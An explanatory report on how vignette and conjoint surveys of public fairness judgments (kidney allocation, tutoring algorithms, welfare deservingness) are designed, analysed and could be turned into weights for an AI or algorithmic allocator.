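# Using Vignette and Conjoint Surveys of Public Fairness Judgments to Guide AI Allocation

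## What is a factorial survey, and what could it tell an AI allocator?

A factorial survey is a survey experiment in which people judge invented cases whose traits the researcher varies at random. Sociologists and market researchers have used the method since the 1970s to measure how much each trait affects people's judgments, and some computer scientists now build the results into software that allocates scarce goods. In a typical question, people choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. One patient is 70, had one alcoholic drink per month before diagnosis, and has no other major health problems. The other is 30, had five drinks per day before diagnosis, and has skin cancer in remission.

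Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, put this choice to 289 people recruited online. Three traits with two values each make eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs, and every participant judged all 28. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other illness won 94.0 percent of comparisons. The 70-year-old described above won 56.1 percent, and the 30-year-old with the drinking and the cancer won 43.5 percent. Participants tended to favour younger patients, but the drinking and the cancer together could outweigh a 40-year age difference.

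### Why prediction does not settle the matter

Any rule that gives the kidney to one of these patients puts that patient ahead of the other. A rule that ignores drinking gives it a weight of zero, and a lottery gives every trait a weight of zero, which is also a view about who has the better claim. An *allocator* is a system, usually an AI or an algorithm in this report, that decides who receives a scarce good. Its designers have to make these trade-offs too, either openly or by default.

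One way around this is to predict how many years each patient would gain and give the kidney to whoever would gain most. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating organs in the United States, spent years on versions of this idea. At the time, its kidney list held 92,696 people, and kidneys went mainly to those who had waited longest. According to OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012), the network's kidney committee first considered ranking everyone by the life years they would get from a given organ. It dropped the plan after transplant professionals and others objected that it was too complex, since a patient's priority could swing widely from one kidney to the next. The committee then considered favouring patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but gave that up after lawyers warned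 that people might see it as age discrimination. It settled on a narrower rule, under which the best fifth of kidneys would go first to the fifth of adult patients with the longest predicted survival. The committee expected its whole package of changes to yield 8,380 extra years of life annually. Eidelson (2013) reported in the *Yale Law Journal* that critics still called the plan age discrimination, because it deliberately steered good kidneys towards younger patients.

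Those critics' objection would stand even if every survival forecast were exactly right, because it concerns whether total years gained should decide who gets an organ. OPTN pursued different aims for different organs. Livers went to the patients most likely to die while waiting, and the rules for lungs combined that risk with the chance of surviving the first year after the transplant. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) lists four principles that recur in medical ethics: maximising benefit, treating people equally, favouring those whose survival helps others, and putting the worst off first. A survival forecast is useful for applying several of these principles but gives no basis for choosing between them.

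More computing power doesn't settle how to weigh competing objectives either. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a simulator, built for OPTN's kidney committee, that cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds. The team could then compare thousands of policies on several objectives at once, and it built a website where committee members could explore the results, but someone still had to decide how much of one objective to give up for another.

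For a planned system that would give each kidney patient a single score, OPTN asked people to compare priorities in pairs. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022) reports the answers of 431 participants, who ranked medical urgency first and strongly preferred it to a good match between the expected lifespans of kidney and patient. By January 2025, the committee had settled on ten attributes grouped under five goals (OPTN, 2025). But transplant hospital staff made up 65 percent of Larkin's participants and the general public about 1 percent, and Larkin warned readers not to treat the exercise as a survey of public opinion. The exercise also described each patient by a single feature, such as having no access to dialysis or living near the donor's hospital. Nobody had to choose between an urgent 70-year-old and a less urgent child, the kind of mixed case that makes up a factorial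 survey.

### The parts of the method

An *attribute* is a trait that researchers vary, and its *levels* are the values it can take. In the kidney survey, age is an attribute, and its levels are 30 and 70. A *vignette* is a short description of one invented person or situation. Respondents in a vignette survey usually rate vignettes one at a time, while those in a *conjoint experiment* usually choose between two profiles side by side, as in the kidney survey. The two formats share the same basic design, and the name depends more on discipline than on method. Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer (2022), in *Vignette Analysis*, note that social scientists mostly speak of vignettes and market researchers of conjoint analysis.

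In the review article that opens the same journal issue, Treischl and Wolbring describe a vignette from a study of anti-smoking norms. A man drops into a top-class restaurant for a beer. The restaurant prohibits smoking and no other guest smokes, but he smokes most of the time he is there. The researcher can change any of these details, such as the class of the restaurant or the length of the visit, and see whether people judge the man differently.

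Factorial surveys vary details independently because those details are often correlated in real life. Older patients tend to be sicker, so a record of real decisions cannot easily show whether doctors responded to age or illness. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) describes the same problem in ordinary survey experiments. In one well-known study, some respondents read a news article about a Mexican immigrant and others read the same article about a Russian immigrant. The two versions differed in the immigrant's name, face and birthplace, and readers may also have inferred differences in schooling, language or religion, so nobody could tell which of these affected the answers. If the researcher randomly assigns each attribute independently, 70-year-olds in the survey have cancer about as often as 30-year-olds, and a gap in how often respondents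 choose them can be attributed to the age shown.

An apparent effect of age may still not come from age itself. A respondent who reads "70 years old" may picture someone frail, or someone with ten years left, and favour the younger patient for that reason. Randomisation separates the attributes that the researcher lists, but it doesn't control what respondents infer from them. This matters a good deal for an allocator, because a public that cares about remaining years wants a different rule from one that thinks old people have already had their fair share of life.

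Listing more attributes helps, but the number of possible profiles grows very fast. *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001) describes a study of credit cards with 12 attributes and 35 levels in all, which allow 186,624 possible cards. The researchers picked 64 of them using a design that kept the attributes uncorrelated, and each respondent judged eight. Hainmueller and his co-authors varied eight attributes of imaginary presidential candidates, which also allow 186,624 combinations. They drew profiles at random and showed each respondent six pairs. In another experiment, on immigrants, they restricted the draw so that no respondent saw a doctor who had never been to college.

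Because each person gives so few answers, studies of this size are most informative about the average respondent. The kidney survey is unusual because it has few enough pairs for everyone to see them all.

### From dissertations and credit cards to kidneys

The sociological branch goes back to Peter Rossi and his dissertation adviser, Paul Lazarsfeld. In the abstract of a talk on the method, Jasso, a sociologist at New York University who worked with Rossi in the 1970s, traces its prehistory to Lazarsfeld's comments on that dissertation, which raised the idea of showing respondents descriptions of fictitious families. Rossi later saw that he could combine the control of a factorial experiment, in which every factor varies independently, with the breadth of a social survey. Jasso describes the aim as recovering the "equations-inside-the-head" by which people turn traits into judgments. *Factorial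 Survey Methods for Studying Beliefs and Judgments* (Jasso, 2006) covers both beliefs about how the world is and judgments about how it ought to be. For example, a respondent's belief about which patient will live longer may well feed into their judgment about which patient should get a kidney.

Few researchers used the method for decades; Treischl and Wolbring found only a handful of articles a year until 2006 and a marked rise afterwards. In much of the early work, respondents read about an invented worker and rated how fair the worker's salary was. *From principles to practice* (2025) reports a Swiss survey in which respondents had to divide 18,000 francs among three invented hospital employees, so more for one meant less for another. This is closer to an allocator's position than a rating task, in which a respondent can call everyone underpaid.

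Conjoint analysis, by contrast, began in 1964, when the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a theory of how to obtain numerical measurements from rankings alone, for items that differ in several ways at once. Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the idea into marketing with an article in 1971. Green (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that the two had been using another technique to map how consumers perceive products, and hoped this one would let them measure preferences. Companies adopted it quickly, and by 2001 Green and colleagues referred to thousands of applications. Few political scientists had used the method when Hainmueller and colleagues wrote their article, which showed, among other things, that a fully randomised design could isolate the effect of each attribute without any theory of how respondents make up their minds.

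The method's commercial origins create a problem when it is used to study fairness. A survey that predicts what customers will buy gives a credit-card company what it needs. But the designers of a kidney allocator want to know what would be fair, and a prediction of people's survey answers is at best evidence about that. A *stated judgment* is the answer a respondent gives in the survey, perhaps within seconds and based on three facts about each patient. A *considered value* is what the same person would endorse after reflection, with the relevant facts and without distorting influences.

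### Which question about fairness?

Surveys about fairness and algorithms ask at least three different questions: who should receive a good, whether an algorithm is a fair way to decide, and which mathematical definition of fairness an algorithm should satisfy. The first question is the subject here, and answers to the other two reveal little about it.

Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, studied whether people regard an algorithm as a fair way to decide. In November 2021, a nationally representative sample that included 4,378 American parents read about a school district with too few tutors for the students who needed them. The researchers randomly assigned the district's current method of choosing students, which was counselors' judgment, parents' requests, a simple rule or a weighted lottery. The district was considering a switch to an algorithm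 that predicts which students will have to repeat ninth grade, and the researchers asked which of the two methods was fairer. They also varied the district's racial make-up, which made no difference to the answers.

Most parents chose the algorithm. 81 percent chose it over the lottery and 61 percent over the simple rule. Only 54 to 56 percent chose it over counselors' judgment or parents' requests, and views differed widely between groups. Seventy percent of parents with a college degree thought the algorithm fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40 percent of those with a high school education or less. Sixty-two percent of liberals thought so, compared with 32 percent of conservatives.

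The parents next learned that the algorithm had no previous-district records for students who moved often, many of them from poorer families, and never recommended a tutor for them. Across all four comparisons, 63 percent of parents had called the algorithm fairer; after the update, 43 percent recommended using it. The drop is hard to interpret exactly, because the later question was about what the district should do, not which option was fairer, and because parents heard about the algorithm's faults but not those of the alternatives. Among parents who had first favoured the algorithm, those with less education were more likely to turn against it than the best educated, and those with the lowest incomes were more likely to do so than the richest.

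These percentages don't measure which students the parents would put first. Johnson and Zhang had every method use the same two factors, family finances and school performance, so that parents would focus on the procedure. Some parents still considered who deserves a tutor. One preferred the algorithm to the simple rule, explaining, "Their family income should not be a determining factor." A person can also favour giving the kidney to the 30-year-old and be appalled that a computer makes the choice.

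One mathematical definition of fairness requires an algorithm to overlook the same share of needy students in every group. Another requires a given risk score to correspond to the same risk in every group. When the groups have different shares of students at risk and the predictions are imperfect, an algorithm generally cannot satisfy both. Researchers could ask people which definition they prefer, but even a clear answer would not settle whether tutors should go to the students furthest behind or to those who would gain most.

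### What an allocator can do with the answers

If a survey has established how much weight the public gives to age, drinking and other illness, the designers of an allocator can use the result as its objective, as a constraint on the objective, or as a tie-breaker. Kidney exchanges are an example of where these uses differ. In an exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the best set of swaps.

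If the algorithm's objective is to maximize the public's weights, it picks the set of swaps whose kidney recipients have the highest total weight. It may then pass over two patients the public ranks low to save one the public ranks high. Freedman and colleagues describe such a case and choose not to allow it.

A constraint limits what the objective may take into account. Before their main survey, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 other people to name traits that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and traits that it ought not to. Participants approved of age in 80 answers and rejected it in ten. Most did not find race acceptable, and the patient profiles did not include it. A constraint based on such answers excludes a trait entirely, however well it might predict survival.

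Freedman and colleagues used their weights only as a tie-breaker, to choose among sets of swaps that would all give the largest possible number of transplants. This limits the damage a poor survey can do. Mistaken weights in the objective can reduce the number of transplants, but in a tie-breaker they affect only which patients get them, though that still matters greatly to a patient who misses out.

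## How do survey answers become weights?

Researchers choose the attributes and levels, draw profiles at random, ask respondents to rate the profiles or choose between them, and then estimate how much each level affected the answers. A weight is one of these estimates, such as the priority a patient loses for each daily drink. Each step affects the weights, including the choice of task, because ratings and choices require different calculations.

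### Choosing attributes and building the tasks

A survey can only produce weights for the attributes it includes. For the kidney survey in *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) reviewed transplant practice and earlier studies, then chose eight attributes to describe each patient: number of dependent children, life-years the transplant would add, daily drinks before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, weekly hours the patient could work after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and chance of rejecting the organ.

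Leaving out an attribute can also change the weights of those that remain. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai reanalysed a 2017 experiment by Erik Peterson in which respondents always saw a candidate's party but saw varying numbers of other facts. When each of the other facts appeared 20 percent of the time, belonging to the respondent's own party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 62 percentage points. When each appeared 80 percent of the time, it raised the chance by 38 points. Respondents seem to have used party to guess at missing facts, mostly the candidate's positions on abortion and public spending. If a survey leaves out how many years a patient has left to live, respondents may likewise use the patient's age to guess.

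The size of an effect also depends on which levels the survey compares. A survey that compares 30-year-olds with 70-year-olds will probably find a bigger age effect than one that compares 30-year-olds with 40-year-olds. So a finding that age matters more than drinking is only true of the gaps in age and drinking that the survey tested.

A computer then draws the profiles, usually giving every level of an attribute the same chance of appearing. Keswani and colleagues drew most of their patients this way and showed each participant 60 pairs per session. They also reshuffled the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left. Hainmueller and colleagues varied the order of the attributes between respondents but kept it the same for all six pairs each respondent saw, which made the pairs easier to read.

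### Why randomisation lets us read the effects causally

Suppose a respondent picks a 30-year-old patient over another patient. To know how age affected that choice, we would need to see what the same respondent would have chosen at the same moment if the patient had been 70 and otherwise identical. Nobody can observe that, so researchers compare averages instead.

Randomisation makes the comparison fair because it balances the patients' other traits, the patients they are paired against, and the respondents who judge them. Some respondents may add up pros and cons while others look at one trait and ignore the rest, but the estimate of the average effect across the whole group is still unbiased.

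Pooling the answers requires two more assumptions. The first is that earlier pairs don't affect later answers. This would fail if, say, a patient who has two drinks a day looked better right after one who has ten. Researchers can check this by comparing each respondent's first answer with the later ones. The second assumption is that it doesn't matter which patient appears on the left. Researchers can check this by estimating the effects separately for each position.

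The calculation is more complicated when the researcher rules out some combinations. The immigration experiment by Hainmueller and colleagues left out doctors without college, so a simple comparison of doctors with everyone else would attribute some of the appeal of education to the profession. They instead compare professions within each education level that both professions can have, and then average the differences. The survey gives no information about the excluded combinations.

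### From ratings to weights

If respondents rate one profile at a time, the standard tool is a regression, which finds the set of weights that best reproduces the ratings. For a survey with two ages and two drinking habits, the equation is:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × (aged 70) + b₂ × (five drinks a day) + error

Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits the patient and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose respondents rate the strength of each patient's claim from 1 to 7, and the regression gives b₀ = 5.5, b₁ = −1.0 and b₂ = −1.5. The predicted rating is then 5.5 for a 30-year-old who rarely drinks and 3.0 for a 70-year-old who has five drinks a day. Because the survey randomised both traits independently, removing drinking from the equation would barely change the estimate for age.

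An attribute with more levels needs more terms in the equation. Hainmueller and colleagues used six ages for their presidential candidates, took 36 as the baseline, and estimated a separate effect for each of the other five. If they had entered age as a single number, each year between 36 and 45 would have had to count as much as each year between 68 and 75. If each respondent rates enough vignettes, researchers can also fit a separate equation for each person, as Jasso does, to see how much people's weights differ.

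Many vignettes describe a person together with what that person receives, such as a salary, and ask how fair the amount is. For these, Jasso's justice evaluation function describes the rating, J:

J = θ ln(actual reward / just reward)

The just reward is the amount the respondent thinks right for that person, and ln is the natural logarithm. J is zero when the respondent finds the reward perfectly just, negative when it is too small, and positive when it is too large. *(In)Equality and (In)Justice* (Jasso, 2016) gives an example in which the just reward is 10 and θ is 1. An actual reward of 5 gives J = ln(0.5) = −0.693, and one of 15 gives J = ln(1.5) = 0.405, so a shortfall of 5 counts as more unjust than an excess of 5. Only the ratio of the actual reward to the just reward matters, so receiving half of a large just salary is as unfair, on this function, as receiving half of a small one.

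The remaining term, θ, captures how a respondent uses the scale. According to Jasso's *EITM Lectures* (2012), its size reflects how strongly the person expresses injustice, and it is positive for goods and negative for bads. Waiting time is a bad, so θ is negative. If a respondent with θ = −1 thinks a two-year wait is just and the patient waits four years, J is again −0.693.

The function is most useful to an allocator when solved for the just reward. The survey sets the actual reward at random, so researchers can estimate a respondent's θ by regressing that person's ratings on the logarithm of the reward. They can then calculate the just reward implied by each rating. If a respondent with θ = 1 gives a rating of −0.693 to a reward of 5, the implied just reward is 10. Researchers then regress the logarithms of these just rewards on the traits to estimate what Jasso, in *Studying Justice*,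 calls "just rates of return" to personal characteristics. A rate of 0.08 per year of schooling would mean that the respondent thinks each extra year justifies about 8 percent more pay.

Skipping this step can give a weight the wrong sign. At any salary, a worker with more schooling looks more underpaid to someone who thinks schooling should raise pay. The fairness rating falls as schooling rises, so the plain regression gives schooling a negative coefficient. Someone who treated that coefficient as a weight would conclude that the public wants to pay educated workers less.

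The function works better for goods that come in varying amounts, such as tuition aid, than for goods a person either gets or doesn't, such as a kidney. A respondent can judge a grant to be half of what it should be. But a patient who gets no kidney has an actual reward of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Kidney surveys therefore mostly use paired choices.

### From paired choices to averages

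The *marginal mean* of an attribute level is how often respondents choose profiles with that level, averaged over everything else that varies. The *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE, is the change in a profile's chance of being chosen when one attribute changes level, averaged over the other attributes and over respondents.

Hainmueller and colleagues define the AMCE as an average of differences in probability. To compare ages 30 and 70, each difference is between the chance that respondents choose a 30-year-old patient over a particular opponent and the chance that they choose an otherwise identical 70-year-old over the same opponent. The AMCE is the average of these differences across every combination of the patient's other traits and the opponent's traits. Researchers don't have to calculate each difference, because when the survey draws every attribute independently, the difference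 between the two ages' marginal means is an unbiased estimate of the AMCE.

An invented survey contains 200 pairs of patient profiles, or 400 profiles in total. In it, light drinkers have one drink a month and heavy drinkers have five a day.

| Patient | Times shown | Times chosen | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, light drinker | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Aged 30, heavy drinker | 100 | 40 | 40% |
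| Aged 70, light drinker | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Aged 70, heavy drinker | 100 | 30 | 30% |

Respondents chose the 30-year-olds 120 times out of 200, a marginal mean of 60 percent, and the 70-year-olds 80 times out of 200, or 40 percent. The AMCE of being 30 rather than 70 is therefore 20 percentage points. The marginal means are 65 percent for light drinkers and 35 percent for heavy drinkers, so the AMCE of heavy drinking is −30 points.

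The 60 percent includes contests between two 30-year-olds, so it is not the share of contests that a 30-year-old wins against a 70-year-old. If 100 of the 30-year-olds' 200 appearances were against another 30-year-old, those appearances produced exactly 50 wins, since one of the two always wins. The other 70 wins came from 100 contests against 70-year-olds, so the younger patient won 70 percent of the direct contests. This figure still doesn't show whether most respondents favour the young, because it averages over people who may disagree and is calculated as if every recorded answer were what the respondent meant.

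The AMCE also averages over *interactions*, where the effect of one attribute depends on the level of another. In the table, being 30 rather than 70 adds 30 percentage points for a light drinker (80 percent against 50) but only 10 for a heavy drinker (40 against 30). The AMCE averages these to 20 points, which isn't the right figure for either kind of patient.

If 200 different people had each judged one pair, the 95 percent margin of error on the age effect would be about nine points either way. If 20 people had judged ten pairs each, it would probably be wider, because a person who favours the young in one pair tends to do so in the next. Hainmueller and colleagues adjust for this by treating each respondent's answers as a cluster. Many researchers also risk double counting by storing each choice as two rows of data, one for the winner and one for the loser. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues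 (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, recommend one row per choice, because a choice is only one piece of information, whereas two ratings are two.

### One person's trade-offs

An AMCE describes a group. To describe how one person trades life-years against drinking, researchers often use a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each patient a score and derives the chance of choosing A over B from the difference between their scores. In the form that Keswani and colleagues use, it is:

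ln(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = Σ β × (A's value − B's value)

The left-hand side is the log odds, which is zero when the two choices are equally likely, positive when A is more likely and negative when B is. On the right, the model multiplies each feature's weight, β, by the difference between the two patients on that feature, and Σ means adding up the results.

Suppose a respondent's weights are 0.10 per life-year gained and −0.30 per daily drink. Patient A would gain 20 years from the transplant and had four drinks a day. Patient B would gain 10 years and did not drink.

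- Life-years: 0.10 × (20 − 10) = 1.0
- Drinks: −0.30 × (4 − 0) = −1.2
- Sum: −0.2

The odds of choosing A are e^−0.2, or about 0.82 to 1, which gives A a 45 percent chance. B is slightly ahead even though A would gain twice as many years. If A had three drinks a day instead of four, the sum would be +0.1 and A's chance would be about 52 percent.

The ratio of the weights is the person's rate of exchange, three life-years per daily drink. A would need to gain 22 years to score the same as B. The overall size of the weights reflects how predictable the person's choices are. Doubling both weights would leave the rate of exchange unchanged but lower A's chance of being chosen from 45 to 40 percent. An allocator that always gives the kidney to the patient with the higher score therefore needs only the ratios.

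Keswani and colleagues estimate the weights by fitting a logistic regression to each participant's choices, which means finding the values of β that make those choices most probable. With eight features and 60 pairs in a session, each person gives enough answers for a rough set of weights.

The estimates require stronger assumptions than an AMCE does. In this simple model, the fifth daily drink counts against a patient exactly as much as the first, and drinking counts against a 30-year-old as much as it does against a 70-year-old. Researchers can add interaction terms, but they must then estimate more weights from the same 60 answers. Weights are also hard to estimate for people who follow strict rules. If someone always picks the patient with more life-years, whatever else is different, a larger weight on life-years always fits the choices a little better, so no finite weight fits best.

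Unlike an AMCE, the model gives each patient a score. A's is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 and B's is 1.0. The model can also score patients the respondent never saw. For example, a third patient who would gain 15 years and had one drink a day would score 1.2, ahead of both.

### What ratings and forced choices hide

A rating measures how strong a claim the respondent thinks one patient has, or how fair one reward is. A forced choice measures which patient the respondent would choose when only one can get the kidney. Hainmueller and colleagues note that forced choice is the most widely used format, partly because it resembles real decisions, but that some analysts prefer ratings because they contain more detailed information.

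Ratings may not show what respondents would do under scarcity, because a respondent can give every patient a seven. People also use scales differently, so one respondent's five may express the same view as another's seven. For fairness ratings, Jasso's θ estimates part of this difference.

The information that forced choices hide matters more in fairness research, where "equally" is a valid answer. Suppose respondents split 50–50 between two patients. They may all have thought the claims were equal and picked at random, or half may have been certain about one patient and half about the other. The data would look identical, although a lottery would match everyone's view in the first case and nobody's in the second. Respondents also can't answer "neither". Someone who thinks drinking should never count against a patient still has to pick one when two patients differ only in their drinking.

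Asking respondents for both choices and ratings can help distinguish indifference from division when the choices split evenly. In their candidate experiment, Hainmueller and colleagues had respondents choose between two candidates and then rate each from 1 to 7. But respondents gave the ratings right after choosing, so they may have adjusted them to match their choices. The researchers suggest that future studies randomly assign people to one format or the other.

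### The mix of profiles changes the average

An AMCE depends on how often each combination of traits appears in the survey. In the invented table, light and heavy drinkers were equally common, so the age effects of 30 and 10 points averaged to 20. If respondents had the same preferences but 90 percent of the patients had been light drinkers, the average would have been 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 28 points. If 90 percent had been heavy drinkers, it would have been 12. Both figures assume the same mix of opponents, and changing that mix could move the average again.

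De la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed conjoint articles published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88 percent gave every level of an attribute the same chance of appearing. They then reanalysed a 2019 study by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 respondents each judged ten pairs of candidates for Congress or the presidency. Two-thirds of the invented Republicans were neutral on abortion or pro-choice, whereas a pro-life group's scorecard of 296 actual Republican legislators identified only two as neutral and one as pro-choice.

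With the original mix of traits, being a woman had almost no effect in congressional races, at −0.09 percentage points, but that figure averaged over many combinations of traits that are rare among real candidates. De la Cuesta and colleagues then fitted a model to the answers and used it to simulate the same experiment with candidates who resembled the members of the 115th Congress. The effect of being a woman was −1.98 points with a Republican mix of traits and +5.69 points with a Democratic mix.

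Switching to a realistic mix made little difference for presidential candidates, because gender barely interacted with other attributes in those races. A different mix changes the average only if the attribute being studied interacts with others. When the mix does matter, researchers can't solve the problem by adjusting for one obvious attribute. In a direct reanalysis of the original answers, party accounted for less than a fifth of the gap between the original result for Congress and the result for the Democratic mix. The rest came from several smaller differences, such as candidates' positions on military spending.

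Hainmueller and colleagues recommend equal chances unless there is a strong reason to use another mix, because they worry that researchers could pick one that exaggerates the effect they hope to find. De la Cuesta and colleagues reply, in effect, that equal chances are also a choice, and one that few researchers defend. For an allocator, the view of de la Cuesta and colleagues seems clearly better. The designers of a kidney allocator can see from the waiting list which combinations of traits are common, while many of the questions in a survey with equal chances may be about patients who almost never appear.

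If the survey simply copied the waiting list, age and illness would again go together, and researchers would need to reweight the answers to separate them. De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest a mixed design for studies focused on one or two attributes. For age, this design would give each patient in the survey a random age, with every age equally likely, and draw all the other traits together from the list. Age would then be unrelated to the other traits, which would still appear in realistic combinations. Researchers can also reweight an old survey, but the estimates become much less precise when the kinds of patients common on the list were rare in the survey.

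An allocator has to rank particular patients, so even a realistic average isn't quite the right weight. If age counts for 30 points among light drinkers and 10 among heavy drinkers, the designers should build in both numbers rather than their average.

### The baseline changes comparisons between groups

Designers may also want to know whether different groups agree, for example whether people who drink are more lenient towards patients who drink. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, show that comparing AMCEs between groups can be badly misleading, because every AMCE is measured from a baseline level that the researcher picks.

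Suppose a survey uses three levels of drinking, equally common, and respondents choose patients at these invented rates:

| Patient's drinking | Chosen by abstainers | Chosen by drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% |
| Two a day | 50% | 60% |
| Five a day | 30% | 30% |

Abstainers and drinkers chose profiles with five drinks a day equally often, but the choice of baseline changes which group looks harsher on heavy drinking. With "none" as the baseline, the AMCE of five drinks a day is −40 points among abstainers and −30 among drinkers, so abstainers look harsher. With "two a day" as the baseline, it is −20 among abstainers and −30 among drinkers, so drinkers look harsher. The groups disagree only about the other two levels, and that disagreement affects the estimate for five a day because the estimate is measured relative to one of them.

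Each AMCE is correct for its own group. Among abstainers, having five drinks a day rather than none reduces support for a patient by 40 points. But the difference between two groups' AMCEs should not be read as a difference in how much they favour one kind of patient. Leeper and colleagues found that most published conjoint studies use AMCEs to describe how favourably people see something, often by comparing groups, and that the resulting differences can have "arbitrary sign, size, and significance."

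They recommend comparing marginal means, which need no baseline, and running an omnibus F-test, a single test of whether the groups differ at all. The test checks whether a model with separate weights for each group fits the answers better than a model with one shared set, by more than chance would explain. The result is the same whichever baseline the researcher uses.

Marginal means from forced choices also show only relative preferences. Every pair has one winner, so when all levels are equally common, a group's marginal means must average 50 percent, as they do in both columns of the table. A group that is harsher on heavy drinkers than the other group will therefore appear to favor some other patients more. Only ratings could show that one group thinks all of these patients have a stronger claim than the other group does.

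## Who do people say deserves help?

Most research on who deserves help has focused on people on welfare, because researchers wanted to explain why voters support some benefits and not others. Studies repeatedly find the same few considerations, mainly effort, need, and responsibility for one's own trouble. Their weights depend heavily on the good and on who is asking for it, so the designers of a kidney allocator can't simply use weights from a survey about unemployment benefits.

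### The lazy and the unlucky

The *deservingness heuristic* is the quick judgment that the unlucky deserve help and the lazy do not. Researchers used to think people learned it from their culture, especially in individualistic countries with small welfare states, such as the United States. The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen argued instead, in *Social Welfare as Small‐Scale Help* (2012), that humans evolved it.

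His argument, which he retold in *Social Welfare and Evolved Intuitions about Helping* (2014), starts with hunter-gatherers deciding whether to share meat or roots. Sharing could be a matter of life and death, and people did better if they shared with those who would return the favour when their luck changed. Someone who had tried and failed to find food would probably return it, while someone who never tried would not. If natural selection favoured people who could tell the two apart, modern humans should look for signs of effort whatever culture they grew up in. They should also judge a stranger on welfare much as they would judge a friend who needs a favour.

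Petersen tested both predictions with a memory task in nationally representative surveys in the United States and Denmark. In such tasks, participants read about several people and later try to remember which detail belonged to whom. If they mix up two lazy people more often than they mix up a lazy person and an unlucky one, they have probably sorted everyone into those two groups. Danes and Americans paid equal attention to whether someone was lazy or unlucky, and they stopped paying attention to whether the help came from a friend or from the government.

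These results suggest that people in both countries sort recipients the same way, but they don't show where the habit comes from. Denmark and the United States have very different welfare states, yet parents and schools in both may teach children to help those who help themselves. Because the task measures memory, it also can't show how much laziness would count against, say, a patient with three children.

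Aarøe and Petersen (2014), in *Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare*, asked for policy opinions instead. They gave about 1,000 people in each country one of three descriptions at random. The first said only that a man was on social welfare. The second said he had always had a job, had lost it through a work-related injury and was very motivated to find another. The third said he was clearly lazy and couldn't be bothered to look for work. Everyone then said whether the eligibility rules should be stricter for people like him.

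When given no further details about the man, Americans were more sceptical of him than Danes were. They were also more likely to associate welfare with laziness. Once participants knew whether the man was unlucky or lazy, the national difference disappeared. Americans and Danes seem to have disagreed mainly because they imagined different men. Respondents to a kidney survey may likewise make their own assumptions about what caused a patient's illness.

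The unlucky man, though, had an injury, a good work record and plenty of motivation, so the experiment can't show which of these made people favor helping him. The lazy man was explicitly described as lazy. Hospital records and benefits files have no field for "clearly lazy", so an allocator would have to infer laziness from something like missed appointments, which can have other causes.

### Five criteria instead of one

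The sociologist Wim van Oorschot had proposed a longer list in 2000. Its five criteria are control, attitude, reciprocity, identity and need, or CARIN for short.

| Criterion | A claimant seems more deserving if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | the hardship is not their fault | Their employer went bankrupt |
| Attitude | they are grateful and compliant | They are thankful for the benefit |
| Reciprocity | they have contributed or are trying to | They paid social security contributions for eight years |
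| Identity | they belong to the respondent's own group | They come from the same country |
| Need | their hardship is greater | They have three children to support |

Crabtree and Wehde (2022), in *Who deserves what and why during the COVID‐19 pandemic*, presented these criteria to 1,650 Americans as statements about whole groups, such as that most recipients "show little gratitude to society". Half the sample rated people on traditional welfare, and half rated people on government programmes created for the pandemic. The pandemic recipients had better average scores on all four criteria that the researchers could compare. On a six-point scale, they scored 4.43 for not being to blame, compared with 3.99 for traditional recipients.

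It is obvious why a pandemic makes people look less responsible for losing their income, but less obvious why it makes them look more grateful. Perhaps respondents who think well of a group in one way tend to think well of it in others. Vignettes can separate the criteria only if the criteria are distinct.

Knotz, Gandenberger and colleagues (2021), in *A Recast Framework for Welfare Deservingness Perceptions*, point out that two of these criteria, attitude and reciprocity, overlapped. Under the usual definitions, an unemployed person who applies for jobs shows both a good attitude and reciprocity. They therefore narrowed attitude to expressions of gratitude, limited reciprocity to past contributions, and added a new criterion, effort, for what the person is doing now.

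They tested the new list in 2019 on 360 Americans and 400 Germans, in samples that resembled the two populations in age, gender and education. Each respondent read about eight unemployed men, all aged 35 and with average incomes in their last jobs, and said how much each man should receive, as a percentage of his former salary. The researchers randomly varied why each man was out of work, how hard he was looking for a job, how long he had paid contributions, his country of birth and how many people he supported. They also varied whether he saw benefits as earned or as generous aid he was thankful for.

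Whether a man had chosen to leave his job and whether he was looking for work had the largest effects on the benefit people gave him. Resigning rather than being laid off lowered the benefit by about 10% of his former pay, and so did not looking for work. For someone who used to earn $4,000 a month, that is $400 a month. Eight years of contributions rather than one significantly raised the benefit in both Germany and the United States, while four years did so only in the United States. Supporting a partner, or a partner and one child, made no significant difference, but supporting a partner and three children did. Germans gave less to men from Italy, Romania or Morocco than to native Germans, but not to men from Austria. Americans gave less to men from Canada, Vietnam or Pakistan than to native-born Americans, but not to men from Mexico.

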